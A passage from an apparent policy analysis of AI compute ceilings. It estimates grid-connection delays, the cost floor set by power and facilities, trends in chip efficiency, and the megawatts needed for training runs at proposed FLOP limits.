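The 55-month wait for power plants affects a data center only if the grid has too little generation to serve it. If a region has no spare capacity, which CSIS believes is true of most of the country, a data center there may have to wait for a new plant that is itself in a queue.

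The seven-year figure does describe data centers, but it is the longest wait in the most crowded market in the world. Developers keep building in Northern Virginia because it has excellent internet connections and is close to many users. Those advantages help data centers answer users' questions quickly, but they matter very little for training.

Equipment shortages can delay a project that already has its permits and connection agreement. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but CSIS estimated that a developer who ordered turbines at the time of its paper would probably not have a working plant until 2030 or later. Some of the waits in the table overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the delay. For example, a developer can order a transformer while engineers are still studying the connection, but this risks money on a site that may never get permission to connect.

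### Local refusals and federal rules

Communities can also refuse a data center. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) found that by August most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Voters have been hostile too. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 measures limiting data centers and one favoring them as of mid-November.

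On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Other governors and legislatures have been reluctant to follow, according to Aton, so a developer turned away by one state can still look for a site in another.

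The federal government has been trying to speed up grid connections. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to write rules for connecting large users. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. It wanted them to study requests faster, make clear who pays for upgrades, and accommodate data centers that have their own power plants or can reduce their demand. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reported that one commissioner warned FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act.

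All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. PJM's is the most ambitious. It would study power plants and large users together and cut the expected study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Developers would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build. MISO, the operator in the central United States, proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and would charge developers for grid upgrades even if they never built the site. The fee would discourage speculative requests but not a serious late entrant, since it is less than 0.1% of the $380 million that a site with 10 megawatts of IT power costs at Epoch AI's prices.

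These are still proposals, and FERC may not approve them. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

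The new rules would also leave out much of the country, because the Texas operator is not among the six and some regions have no such operator. FERC has kept the Department of Energy's broader proposal open for those regions, according to the law firm White & Case. Faster studies also do not get transformers or turbines built any sooner. PJM says the part it can influence as a planner is how quickly it studies new projects.

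### Gigawatt sites and runs of fixed size

The evidence for this view shows that power delays large American data centers. It is much weaker evidence that power would delay a late entrant that wants to complete one run under a compute ceiling, mainly because of the difference in size.

Anthropic's 5-gigawatt site is meant for the largest training run of 2028, with no compute ceiling in force. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies that these chips would draw about 10 megawatts, one five-hundredth of what Anthropic expects to need. New York's pause would not apply to a site that small.

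xAI's data center in Memphis illustrates the difference. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. A developer with a 10^25 ceiling could have worked with the original connection, and its run would have taken 29 days in place of 23. This is a single case, and other sites may have less power to spare. But it shows that a connection can be hopelessly small for a company at the frontier and still be nearly enough for a capped run.

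A late entrant also loses less by waiting under a fixed ceiling. CSIS attributes developers' hurry to the race at the AI frontier and to fast-growing demand for AI services. Without a ceiling, a company that gets its power two years late finds that its rivals have moved on to larger models. With one, the permitted size stays the same and better chips reduce the power that a run of that size needs, so a developer could need fewer megawatts when it leaves the queue than when it joined. It would still lose two years, which could matter a great deal to a government that wanted a model for military use.

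Developers can also locate a training run wherever power is available. CSIS reports that developers of training sites are already moving to places with shorter waits, and that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data center capacity, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. A firm can choose among regions or rent space in another country. A national government that wants to train on its own territory has fewer choices, but it can overrule local opposition and put its own project at the front of the queue.

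The claim that power matters more than chips is also weaker for late entrants, because it comes from companies that already have chips. Microsoft could have processors in storage because it had been able to buy so many. Its experience is little evidence about a firm or state that Nvidia will not supply or that export controls prevent from buying.

A ceiling on training would not eliminate the queues, however, because none of the proposed limits on the size of a run would stop companies from building data centers to serve users. A late entrant would still compete with them for substations, transformers and turbines. This competition would matter most under the ceilings of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and Miotti propose. A run of that size on H100s would need about a gigawatt to finish in 23 days, and more than a hundred megawatts even if spread over six months.

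## Whether power and buildings put a floor under the price as chips get cheaper

If the hardware were free, a run of 10^25 FLOP on a site shared with other users would still cost about $1 million in power and facilities at current prices. Lower chip prices don't reduce this floor, but better energy efficiency does, and chips have been improving in both respects at similar rates.

### The floor formula

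A run costs the number of chip-hours it takes, multiplied by the cost of one chip-hour:

cost = F × (h + s·w) ÷ r

F is the size of the run in FLOP, and r is the useful FLOP that one chip performs in an hour. The hourly hardware cost h covers the chip and its share of the server and network. The site sets aside w kilowatts of IT power for each chip, and s is the power and facility cost of one such kilowatt for an hour. With free hardware, h is zero:

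cost floor = F × s·w ÷ r

For a run of a given size, the floor depends only on site costs (s) and energy efficiency (r ÷ w, the useful FLOP per kilowatt-hour).

In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, power and facilities cost $2.15 billion a year. Dividing by a million kilowatts and 8,760 hours gives s = 24.5 cents per kilowatt-hour of IT capacity, of which construction is 17.8 cents and electricity 6.7 cents. Servers and networking cost another 71 cents.

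This calculation uses Nvidia's B200 chip. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its peak speed as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and its energy use as 0.44 joules per trillion FLOP, which together imply a power draw of about one kilowatt. Epoch AI's factor for the rest of the server and the network raises that to w = 1.74 kilowatts. At 50% utilization, r is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. One chip-hour therefore costs $1.24 for hardware and $0.43 for power and facilities.

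| Ceiling, in FLOP | Cost of the run | Cost floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| 10^25 | $4.1 million | $1.05 million |
| 10^27 | $410 million | $105 million |

These figures leave out staff, experiments and failed attempts. They also use prices for a very large site, and a small one would cost more per kilowatt.

A state that built a data center for a single run would pay far more. To finish 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, it would need about 1,140 B200s and 2 megawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt, the facility alone would cost $24 million. If the state could wait a year, it would need a quarter of the capacity and pay about $6 million.

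Even free hardware would cut the bill on a shared site by at most about fourfold, because power and facilities are a quarter of the total. The maximum cut would be two and a half fold if their share were 40%, as in Bernstein's figures, and about fivefold if it were 19%, the lowest estimate for Foxconn's site.

### Cheaper chips and more efficient chips

If a training run costs $100, with $75 going to hardware and $25 to power and facilities, halving hardware prices would cut the total to $62.50, assuming efficiency stays the same. The power and facility share would rise from 25% to 40%. If hardware prices fell by 90% instead, the total would be $32.50 and the share 77%. Further cuts in chip prices would then save the developer very little.

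Prices can fall this way when competition reduces a chip designer's profit or a government subsidizes chips. Epoch AI's price data show that in late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Much of the gap is Nvidia's profit, since Google gets its own chips for roughly what they cost to make. If a late entrant could get chips 2.5 times cheaper, and chips make up two-thirds of hardware spending as in Bernstein's breakdown, the power and facility share would rise from 25% to about 36%.

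Now suppose a new chip has the same price and power draw as the old one but is twice as fast. The run needs half as many chip-hours, so hardware, electricity and facility costs all halve. Power and facilities still make up 25% of the bill, but the floor they set is half as high.

Across the AI industry, efficiency gains have not reduced electricity use. S&P Global (2026) describes a rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads developers to train larger models and users to ask for more. A compute ceiling removes part of this effect by fixing F, so a developer at the ceiling cannot spend the savings on a larger run.

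### How fast the two trends run

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The figure describes the average dollar spent on chips, so it rises when buyers switch to a new generation. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, took over the market.

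The usual figure for energy efficiency, a 40% improvement each year, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats it and concludes that watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat. But the same overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year, and a threefold gain in computation per watt from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, which is about 32% a year.

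Recent progress may therefore be slower than 40%. Zheng and colleagues' data show the same slowdown. Between 2016 and 2020, the energy Nvidia's chips needed per 16-bit FLOP fell by a factor of 11, partly because Nvidia added circuits designed for AI arithmetic. Over the next four years, it fell by a factor of three.

Other estimates differ on which trend is faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an earlier study, found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years and energy efficiency every 3.0 years. Zheng and colleagues found nearly equal rates: the cost per unit of computing speed fell by 30% a year and energy per FLOP by 31%. They fitted Epoch AI's hardware data, so their result is not independent confirmation.

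Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that performance grew faster per watt than per dollar, the reverse of what Epoch AI's earlier study found. Across 102 Nvidia data-center chips released through 2025, performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by about 55% a year per watt and 41% a year per dollar. The rates differ because release prices rose by 15% a year while rated power rose by only 5%.

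The table converts all of these to yearly gains. The last two columns assume that each pair of trends continues for five years, that servers and networks improve along with the chips, and that site costs per kilowatt stay constant.

| Estimate | Price-performance | Energy efficiency | Power and facility share after five years, from 25% | Floor falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 39% | 26% | 35% | 3.2 |
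| Epoch AI, latest figures | 49% | 40% | 31% | 5.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 43% | 45% | 24% | 6.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 55% | 17% | 9 |

If efficiency grows by 30% a year and price-performance by 49%, the share of the cost that goes to power and facilities reaches 40%, and the floor falls by a factor of 3.7. The evidence therefore does not show whether that share will grow, but in every case the floor falls to a third of its present level or less.

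Whole machines follow much the same trend as single chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by a factor of 2.0. Power per dollar of hardware therefore rose by only about 5% a year.

Google's record is similar. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that performance per watt rose by a factor of 29 between 2017 and 2025, or 53% a year. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounted for a doubling. Without the switch, the gain averaged 40% a year, and efficiency barely changed between the 2021 and 2023 models.

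The next Nvidia generation, Vera Rubin, should lower the floor again. Nvidia claims in its datasheet that Rubin can train a model with a quarter of the chips that the GB200 needs. S&P Global notes that each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as a Blackwell chip, so the power needed for the same run would fall by half rather than three-quarters. Hardware costs would fall less, by 38%, because Foxconn's racks cost $32 billion per gigawatt, compared with $26 billion for servers and networking in Epoch AI's model. Power and facilities would then make up about 21% of the total. These estimates rely on Nvidia's claim about its own product, and the saving will vary from model to model.

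### When a free old chip is no bargain

Old chips use more electricity per FLOP than new ones, and they take up more of the building and the grid connection. So even if a late entrant could get richer developers' discarded chips for free, at some point running them would cost more than buying and running new chips for the same amount of compute.

If power and facilities are a quarter of a new chip's hourly cost, each kilowatt of new hardware costs four times as much per hour as a kilowatt of free hardware. The new chip is therefore cheaper once it does more than four times as much work per kilowatt-hour. Reaching a fourfold gap takes 4.1 years if efficiency improves by 40% a year, and 5.3 years if it improves by 30%.

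When the B200 came out, using free A100s was still cheaper than using new B200s, because the B200 did only about three times as much computation per watt. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3 million on free A100s and $4.1 million on new B200s. If Rubin chips do twice as much per watt as the B200, they will do nearly six times as much as the A100, and free A100s will become the more expensive choice.

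For some training runs, the break-even comes much sooner. In an example from S&P Global, 2,000 Blackwell chips drawing 4 megawatts replace 8,000 chips from the previous Hopper generation, which includes the H100, drawing 15 megawatts. At Epoch AI's costs, the new cluster would cost about $3,800 an hour including hardware, while the old one would cost about $3,700 an hour even if its chips were free. But according to the specifications for 16-bit arithmetic, the B200, a Blackwell chip, performs only 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the H100. The larger gap in S&P's example probably comes from lower-precision number formats and faster links between chips, which not every run can use.

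Developers' practice is roughly consistent with a break-even of four to five years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Frontier developers also replace chips to gain speed, so running costs explain only part of this timing. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that AI chips stay in service for five years, with a range of 4 to 5.5.

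The same calculation predicts that used chips will become almost free near the break-even, when an owner who needs the space and power for something better will let them go. At that point they also stop being a bargain for anyone who has to pay for a site.

A state that already has an idle building and grid connection pays only for electricity, so free old chips remain cheaper than new ones until the new ones are almost 12 times as efficient. That would take about seven years if efficiency improves by 40% a year. Old chips are also useful to a state that cannot buy new ones at any price.

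### What could raise the floor

The floor could stop falling if site costs rose as fast as efficiency. Electricity prices have received the most attention, especially in PJM's region. According to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026), wholesale power there cost $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. The increase shrank afterwards. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026) puts the first-half average at $114.50, which implies roughly $92 in the second quarter. For January to July, Utility Dive (2026) reports $116.53, up 46%, or $37, from the same months of 2025.

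Paying the whole $37 would add $260 million a year to the electricity bill of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site. That would raise the cost floor by 12% and the full cost of a run by 3%. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would offset the rise in the floor in about four months.

People disagree about the cause. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, blames much of the increase on data centers and has called the effect on customers "not reversible". Part of the effect comes through PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future years. PJM uses demand forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, so data centers can raise the price before they are built. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

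Critics reply that the forecasts are to blame. As Ostrovsky describes their argument, Texas also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less. The critics have some support in the figures, since average demand in PJM's region grew by only 2.2% between January and July. Data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market, which could explain at most 28% of the $37 increase. Their full contribution may be larger, because this excludes their effect on energy and transmission prices.

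Utilities have since lowered their estimates of demand from large users, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A special purchase of generating capacity that PJM had planned at 6,800 megawatts might shrink to 630. Howland (2026) also reported, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, that the market monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast. If the critics are right, part of the price increase could disappear, but a real shortage of power plants would keep prices high for longer.

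More demand does not always raise electricity prices. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average retail prices. Where the grid has spare capacity, a new data center helps pay for existing lines and substations.

Construction has a larger effect on the floor because it is almost three-quarters of power and facility costs. A 10% rise in building costs would raise the floor by 7%. Generators and turbines were 6% of Bernstein's budget of $35 billion per gigawatt, or $2.1 billion. If their price doubled, perhaps because manufacturers are booked years ahead, the yearly cost would rise by $270 million, about as much as the PJM increase would add.

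The floor also depends on borrowing costs. Epoch AI uses a commercial cost of capital, which makes a facility cost 13% of its purchase price each year. A government that borrowed at 4% and spread the cost over 20 years would pay 7.4% a year, which would lower the floor by about a third.

Newer chips also need more expensive buildings. S&P Global reports that a rack used to draw 5 to 15 kilowatts, now often draws more than 100, and may soon draw 300 to 500. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so these racks need liquid cooling, which adds about $100 million to $140 million a year to the cost of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model.

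But liquid cooling can save more than it costs. S&P Global puts the PUE of older data centers at 1.5 to 2.0 and the best new ones at about 1.1. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to the 1.14 in Epoch AI's model would save about $190 million a year in electricity. The harder problem for a late entrant is that many existing buildings cannot support such dense racks. A state that wants to avoid new construction may have to use older, less efficient chips.

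Even large increases in both construction costs and electricity prices would only delay the decline. If construction costs doubled and electricity prices tripled, the floor for a run of 10^25 FLOP would rise from $1.05 million to about $2.4 million. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would bring it back to $1.05 million in about two and a half years.

### How efficient chips can get

Energy efficiency cannot improve forever. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much it could improve with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current processors.

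Ho and colleagues started from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum to store bits reliably. Ho and colleagues then estimated that 30 to 3,000 transistors must switch for each FLOP, and added the energy needed to charge the wires between them. That energy depends on the wires' length and voltage, both of which could still fall.

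Because each input is uncertain, they repeatedly drew random values from the plausible ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could plausibly be from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

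The B200 is already part of the way to the central estimate, with a factor of about 130 remaining. Chips would reach that estimate in the late 2030s if they improved by 40% a year, or in the early 2040s at 30% a year. If the rest of the server improved at the same rate and site costs stayed constant, the floor would then be about $8,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $800,000 for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

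Ho and colleagues instead pointed out that as long as energy costs money, the limit caps how much computation a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become. This could make extremely large training runs unaffordable. The limit matters much less under a compute ceiling, which keeps runs from growing large enough to reach it.

Some in the industry expect larger gains. S&P Global reports that Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, has raised its long-term target for performance per watt from a 1,000-fold to a 10,000-fold improvement by 2040. The H100 was about 20 times as efficient as Nvidia's 2016 P100, so even counting from the P100, the target would require chips 500 times as efficient as the H100, more than twice the central estimate. That is within the range of uncertainty, but the target is a supplier's goal and may include gains from lower precision or better system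 design. Ho and colleagues also left out reversible computing, which would recover some of the energy that current chips turn into heat. It could in principle beat their limit, but the chips would need a substantial redesign.

Efficiency gains could slow well before chips reach the physical limit. Epoch AI thinks developers have already captured most of the easy gains from shorter number formats, since common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Memory could also hold chips back. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips grew by 62% a year, but the rate at which they can fetch data from memory grew by only 23%. Chips that spend more time waiting for data do less useful work per kilowatt-hour than their specifications suggest.

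The worst case for late entrants is that efficiency stops improving now while hardware prices keep falling. The floor would then stay at about $1 million for 10^25 FLOP, which almost any government could afford. At 10^27 FLOP it would stay at about $105 million, enough to deter a small firm but not most states.

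## How much power each proposed ceiling requires

A training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs about 0.4 megawatts for 100 days on H100 chips. A run at the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Aguirre and Miotti propose needs about 410 megawatts on the same chips over the same period. Newer chips, a slower schedule and the research that precedes a run can each change these figures by a factor of two or more.

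### A run of 10^24 FLOP, step by step

The calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = size of the run ÷ (peak speed × compute utilization × 3,600)

IT power = chip-hours ÷ hours in the run × IT power per chip

The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization it performs 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^24 FLOP take about 700,000 chip-hours. Utilization is usually 30% to 40%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, produced with Epoch AI. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days, or 2,400 hours. A 10^24 FLOP run of that length needs about 290 chips.

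An H100 is rated at 700 watts. EPRI estimates that the other equipment in and between the servers roughly doubles this, which gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 0.41 megawatts for the whole cluster.

If the cluster drew 0.41 megawatts around the clock, it would use about 1 gigawatt-hour (1,000 megawatt-hours) in 100 days. That would cost about $80,000 at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model. Epoch AI also assumes that servers in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average, and that cooling and electrical losses add a fifth. These two corrections nearly cancel out, so the run uses 0.9 gigawatt-hours and costs $74,000.

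The whole run would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Rental prices support this, since 700,000 chip-hours cost $1.3 million to $1.5 million at the $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour that Epoch AI used for a larger run. The earlier estimate of $0.4 million for B200 chips is lower because it leaves out the rental company's profit and assumes newer chips at a very large site. Electricity is about 7% or 8% of MIRI's estimate, close to its share in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site.

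### The ceilings compared

The next table applies the same method to larger runs. It includes a row for 10^26 FLOP for comparison with current models, although none of the four proposals sets its ceiling there. For the B200, the table uses the same peak speed and IT power per chip as the earlier cost-floor calculation.

| Size of run, in FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | IT power, H100s, 100 days | IT power, B200s, 100 days | IT power, H100s, one year | IT power, B200s, one year |
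|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.1 MW | 0.06 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | 2 MW | 1 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 MW | 22 MW | 11 MW | 6 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 410 MW | 220 MW | 110 MW | 61 MW |

The grid connection has to be larger than these figures. EPRI estimates that cooling and other loads outside the servers add 10% to 30%, so the 410-megawatt cluster needs a connection of roughly 450 to 530 megawatts.

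Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of one kilowatt per H100 would reduce the figures in the H100 columns by almost 30%. The difference matters for a developer with a small connection. With 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 40% utilization and 20% extra power for cooling, a run of 10^25 FLOP on xAI's original 8-megawatt connection in Memphis would take about two months rather than 29 days.

The B200 needs a little over half the power of the H100 for the same work. Nvidia's Rubin chips would halve the requirement again if they perform as Nvidia claims, bringing a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP down to about 110 megawatts. The H100 was just as large an improvement over older chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 19 megawatts to train GPT-4, a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that lasted about three months. H100s could do the same work in the same time with about 11 megawatts.

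### How far a developer can stretch a run

A run that takes twice as long needs half the power, so a state with a 1-megawatt connection could complete any of these runs given enough time. At the 10^27 ceiling with H100s, though, the run would take more than a century.

Few developers have trained a model for much longer than 100 days. EPRI gives training times of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and perhaps 120 days for xAI's Grok 3. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

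EPRI cites a 2022 study in which Sevilla and colleagues concluded that no training run should last longer than 14 or 15 months. Hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish on the same day with a better model. Developers prefer even shorter runs because they want to release models before their rivals do.

A compute ceiling weakens the hardware half of this argument, because better chips let a developer who starts later finish the same computation sooner but not do more of it. Suppose a developer's power is fixed and chips become 40% more efficient each year, or about 2.8% each month. Waiting one month shortens a 36-month run by about one month, which only offsets the delay. A developer planning any shorter run finishes earlier by starting now. Hardware progress alone would therefore justify runs of up to about three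 years, and a three-year run of 10^27 FLOP needs only about 37 megawatts of H100s or 20 megawatts of B200s.

Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because they produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP. A developer that commits to a three-year run will be using three-year-old methods by the end. This matters less under MIRI's proposal, which would ban the use of algorithms developed after the agreement took effect.

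A developer that is breaking the rules also risks discovery if its run is slow. MIRI would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s, and calculated that 16 of them would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. It considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks inspectors might notice it. MIRI's figure implies that the chips run at their full 16-bit speed, or at half their 8-bit speed. At 40% of 16-bit speed, the run would take five years. The cluster would draw only about 22 kilowatts, so a shortage of electricity would not stop such a project.

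### Checking the method against real runs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. For a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula predicts 2.1 million chip-hours, about a quarter less than DeepSeek reported. The reported figure implies a utilization of about 30%, at the bottom of EPRI's range.

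A similar comparison is possible for two other models. The table below gives power for the whole site, so 20% is added to the formula's result to cover cooling and losses. The published figures come from EPRI and Epoch AI.

| Model | Size of run, in FLOP | Length of run | Site power from the formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 57 days | 2.6 MW | about 3 MW |
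| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 90 days | 21 MW | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | about 120 days | 140 MW | 110 to 150 MW |

The formula agrees closely with the published figures, but most of those figures were calculated from the number of chips. They are therefore a better test of the formula's chip counts than of its power per chip. The best evidence on power per chip is xAI's Memphis data center, where 100,000 H100s had a peak power capacity of about 150 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, slightly less than the 1.7 kilowatts the formula assumes.

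Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a larger and less certain case. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run of that size, the formula gives 350 million chip-hours and about 440 gigawatt-hours, both about 40% above Epoch AI's estimates.

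Epoch AI's two estimates imply a utilization of 57%, which would be exceptional for 16-bit arithmetic. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run. If not, one of the estimates is off, which is quite possible because Epoch AI had to rely on vague public statements from xAI. The formula gave too low a figure for DeepSeek-V3 and too high a figure for Grok 4, so the figures for the ceilings could be wrong by about a third in either direction.

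The electricity to train Grok 4 would have cost about $26 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5% of the total training cost. Epoch AI compares the energy used to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, counting fuel as well as electricity. By the same measure, a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about as much energy as 11 Americans do in a year.

### Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently

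The 40% utilization is realistic for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The chips spend much of this stage generating these attempts, during which they perform far fewer useful FLOP per second.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for the first stage and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in its estimates for two Chinese companies. If a developer did half of its permitted FLOP at 40% utilization and half at 10%, it would need two and a half times as many chip-hours as the table assumes. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 10 megawatts of H100s, and a 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would need about a gigawatt.

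The effect would be smaller under MIRI's proposal, because it limits everything after the first stage to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the overall ceiling. Running that tenth at 10% utilization would raise total chip-hours by only 30%.

### The research before the final run

A developer also needs chips for experiments, for generating training data and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and the Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

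| Company | Yearly spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

Denain and Wu caution that the shares measure spending, and that the multiples in FLOP would be smaller because research involves more idle time than a final run. This matters less for power, because a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug still takes up part of the data center's capacity.

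A developer can spread its research over a longer period, so the multiples do not mean that it needs four to ten times the power of a 100-day run. If the whole project takes a year, the multiples apply to the one-year columns. A late entrant at the 10^25 ceiling would then need 5 to 12 megawatts of H100s or 3 to 6 megawatts of B200s, while a 100-day final run alone would need 4 megawatts of H100s or 2 megawatts of B200s. At 10^27, the late entrant would need about 500 to 1,200 megawatts of H100s or 270 to 640 megawatts of B200s.

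Epoch AI's summary of the EPRI study suggests a smaller multiple. According to the summary, AI companies divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users, so a developer would need only about twice the power of its training runs for training and experiments combined. However, "training" there may include models that companies never released, which Denain and Wu count as research. Denain and Wu's figures are more useful here because two of the three come from companies' own accounts.

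### How much research a late entrant can skip

A late entrant can learn from others what works, so it should be able to spend less on experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, since it lags behind the frontier and devotes the largest share to final runs. But Z.ai also lags, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for Hailuo, its family of video models. Without those models, the share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu call a lower bound because they could not subtract the research behind Hailuo from the total.

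Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with little computing power can save on it. One way is to copy published or rumored methods. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

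Another way is to train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was one of several causes.

Small models trained by distillation capture less of what the stronger model can do, and some do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse access. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning, which runs at low utilization.

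These savings do more to help a late entrant build a capable model than to help it reach the ceiling. A state that distills a strong model may get the abilities it wants with a tenth of the permitted FLOP. MIRI's proposal would make this easier, since people could keep using models that exist when the agreement starts and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilization, that training would take about 120 H100s and less than 0.2 megawatts for 100 days. A late entrant that started from an openly published model would therefore need less power than one that trained its own model up to the 10^24 FLOP limit.

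For a state that trains its own model, MiniMax's multiple of four is a reasonable estimate if the state mostly follows other developers, and OpenAI's multiple of ten is a pessimistic estimate. A state that repeated a published recipe exactly could need less than four, but none of the three companies did that.

### How the ceilings compare with frontier models

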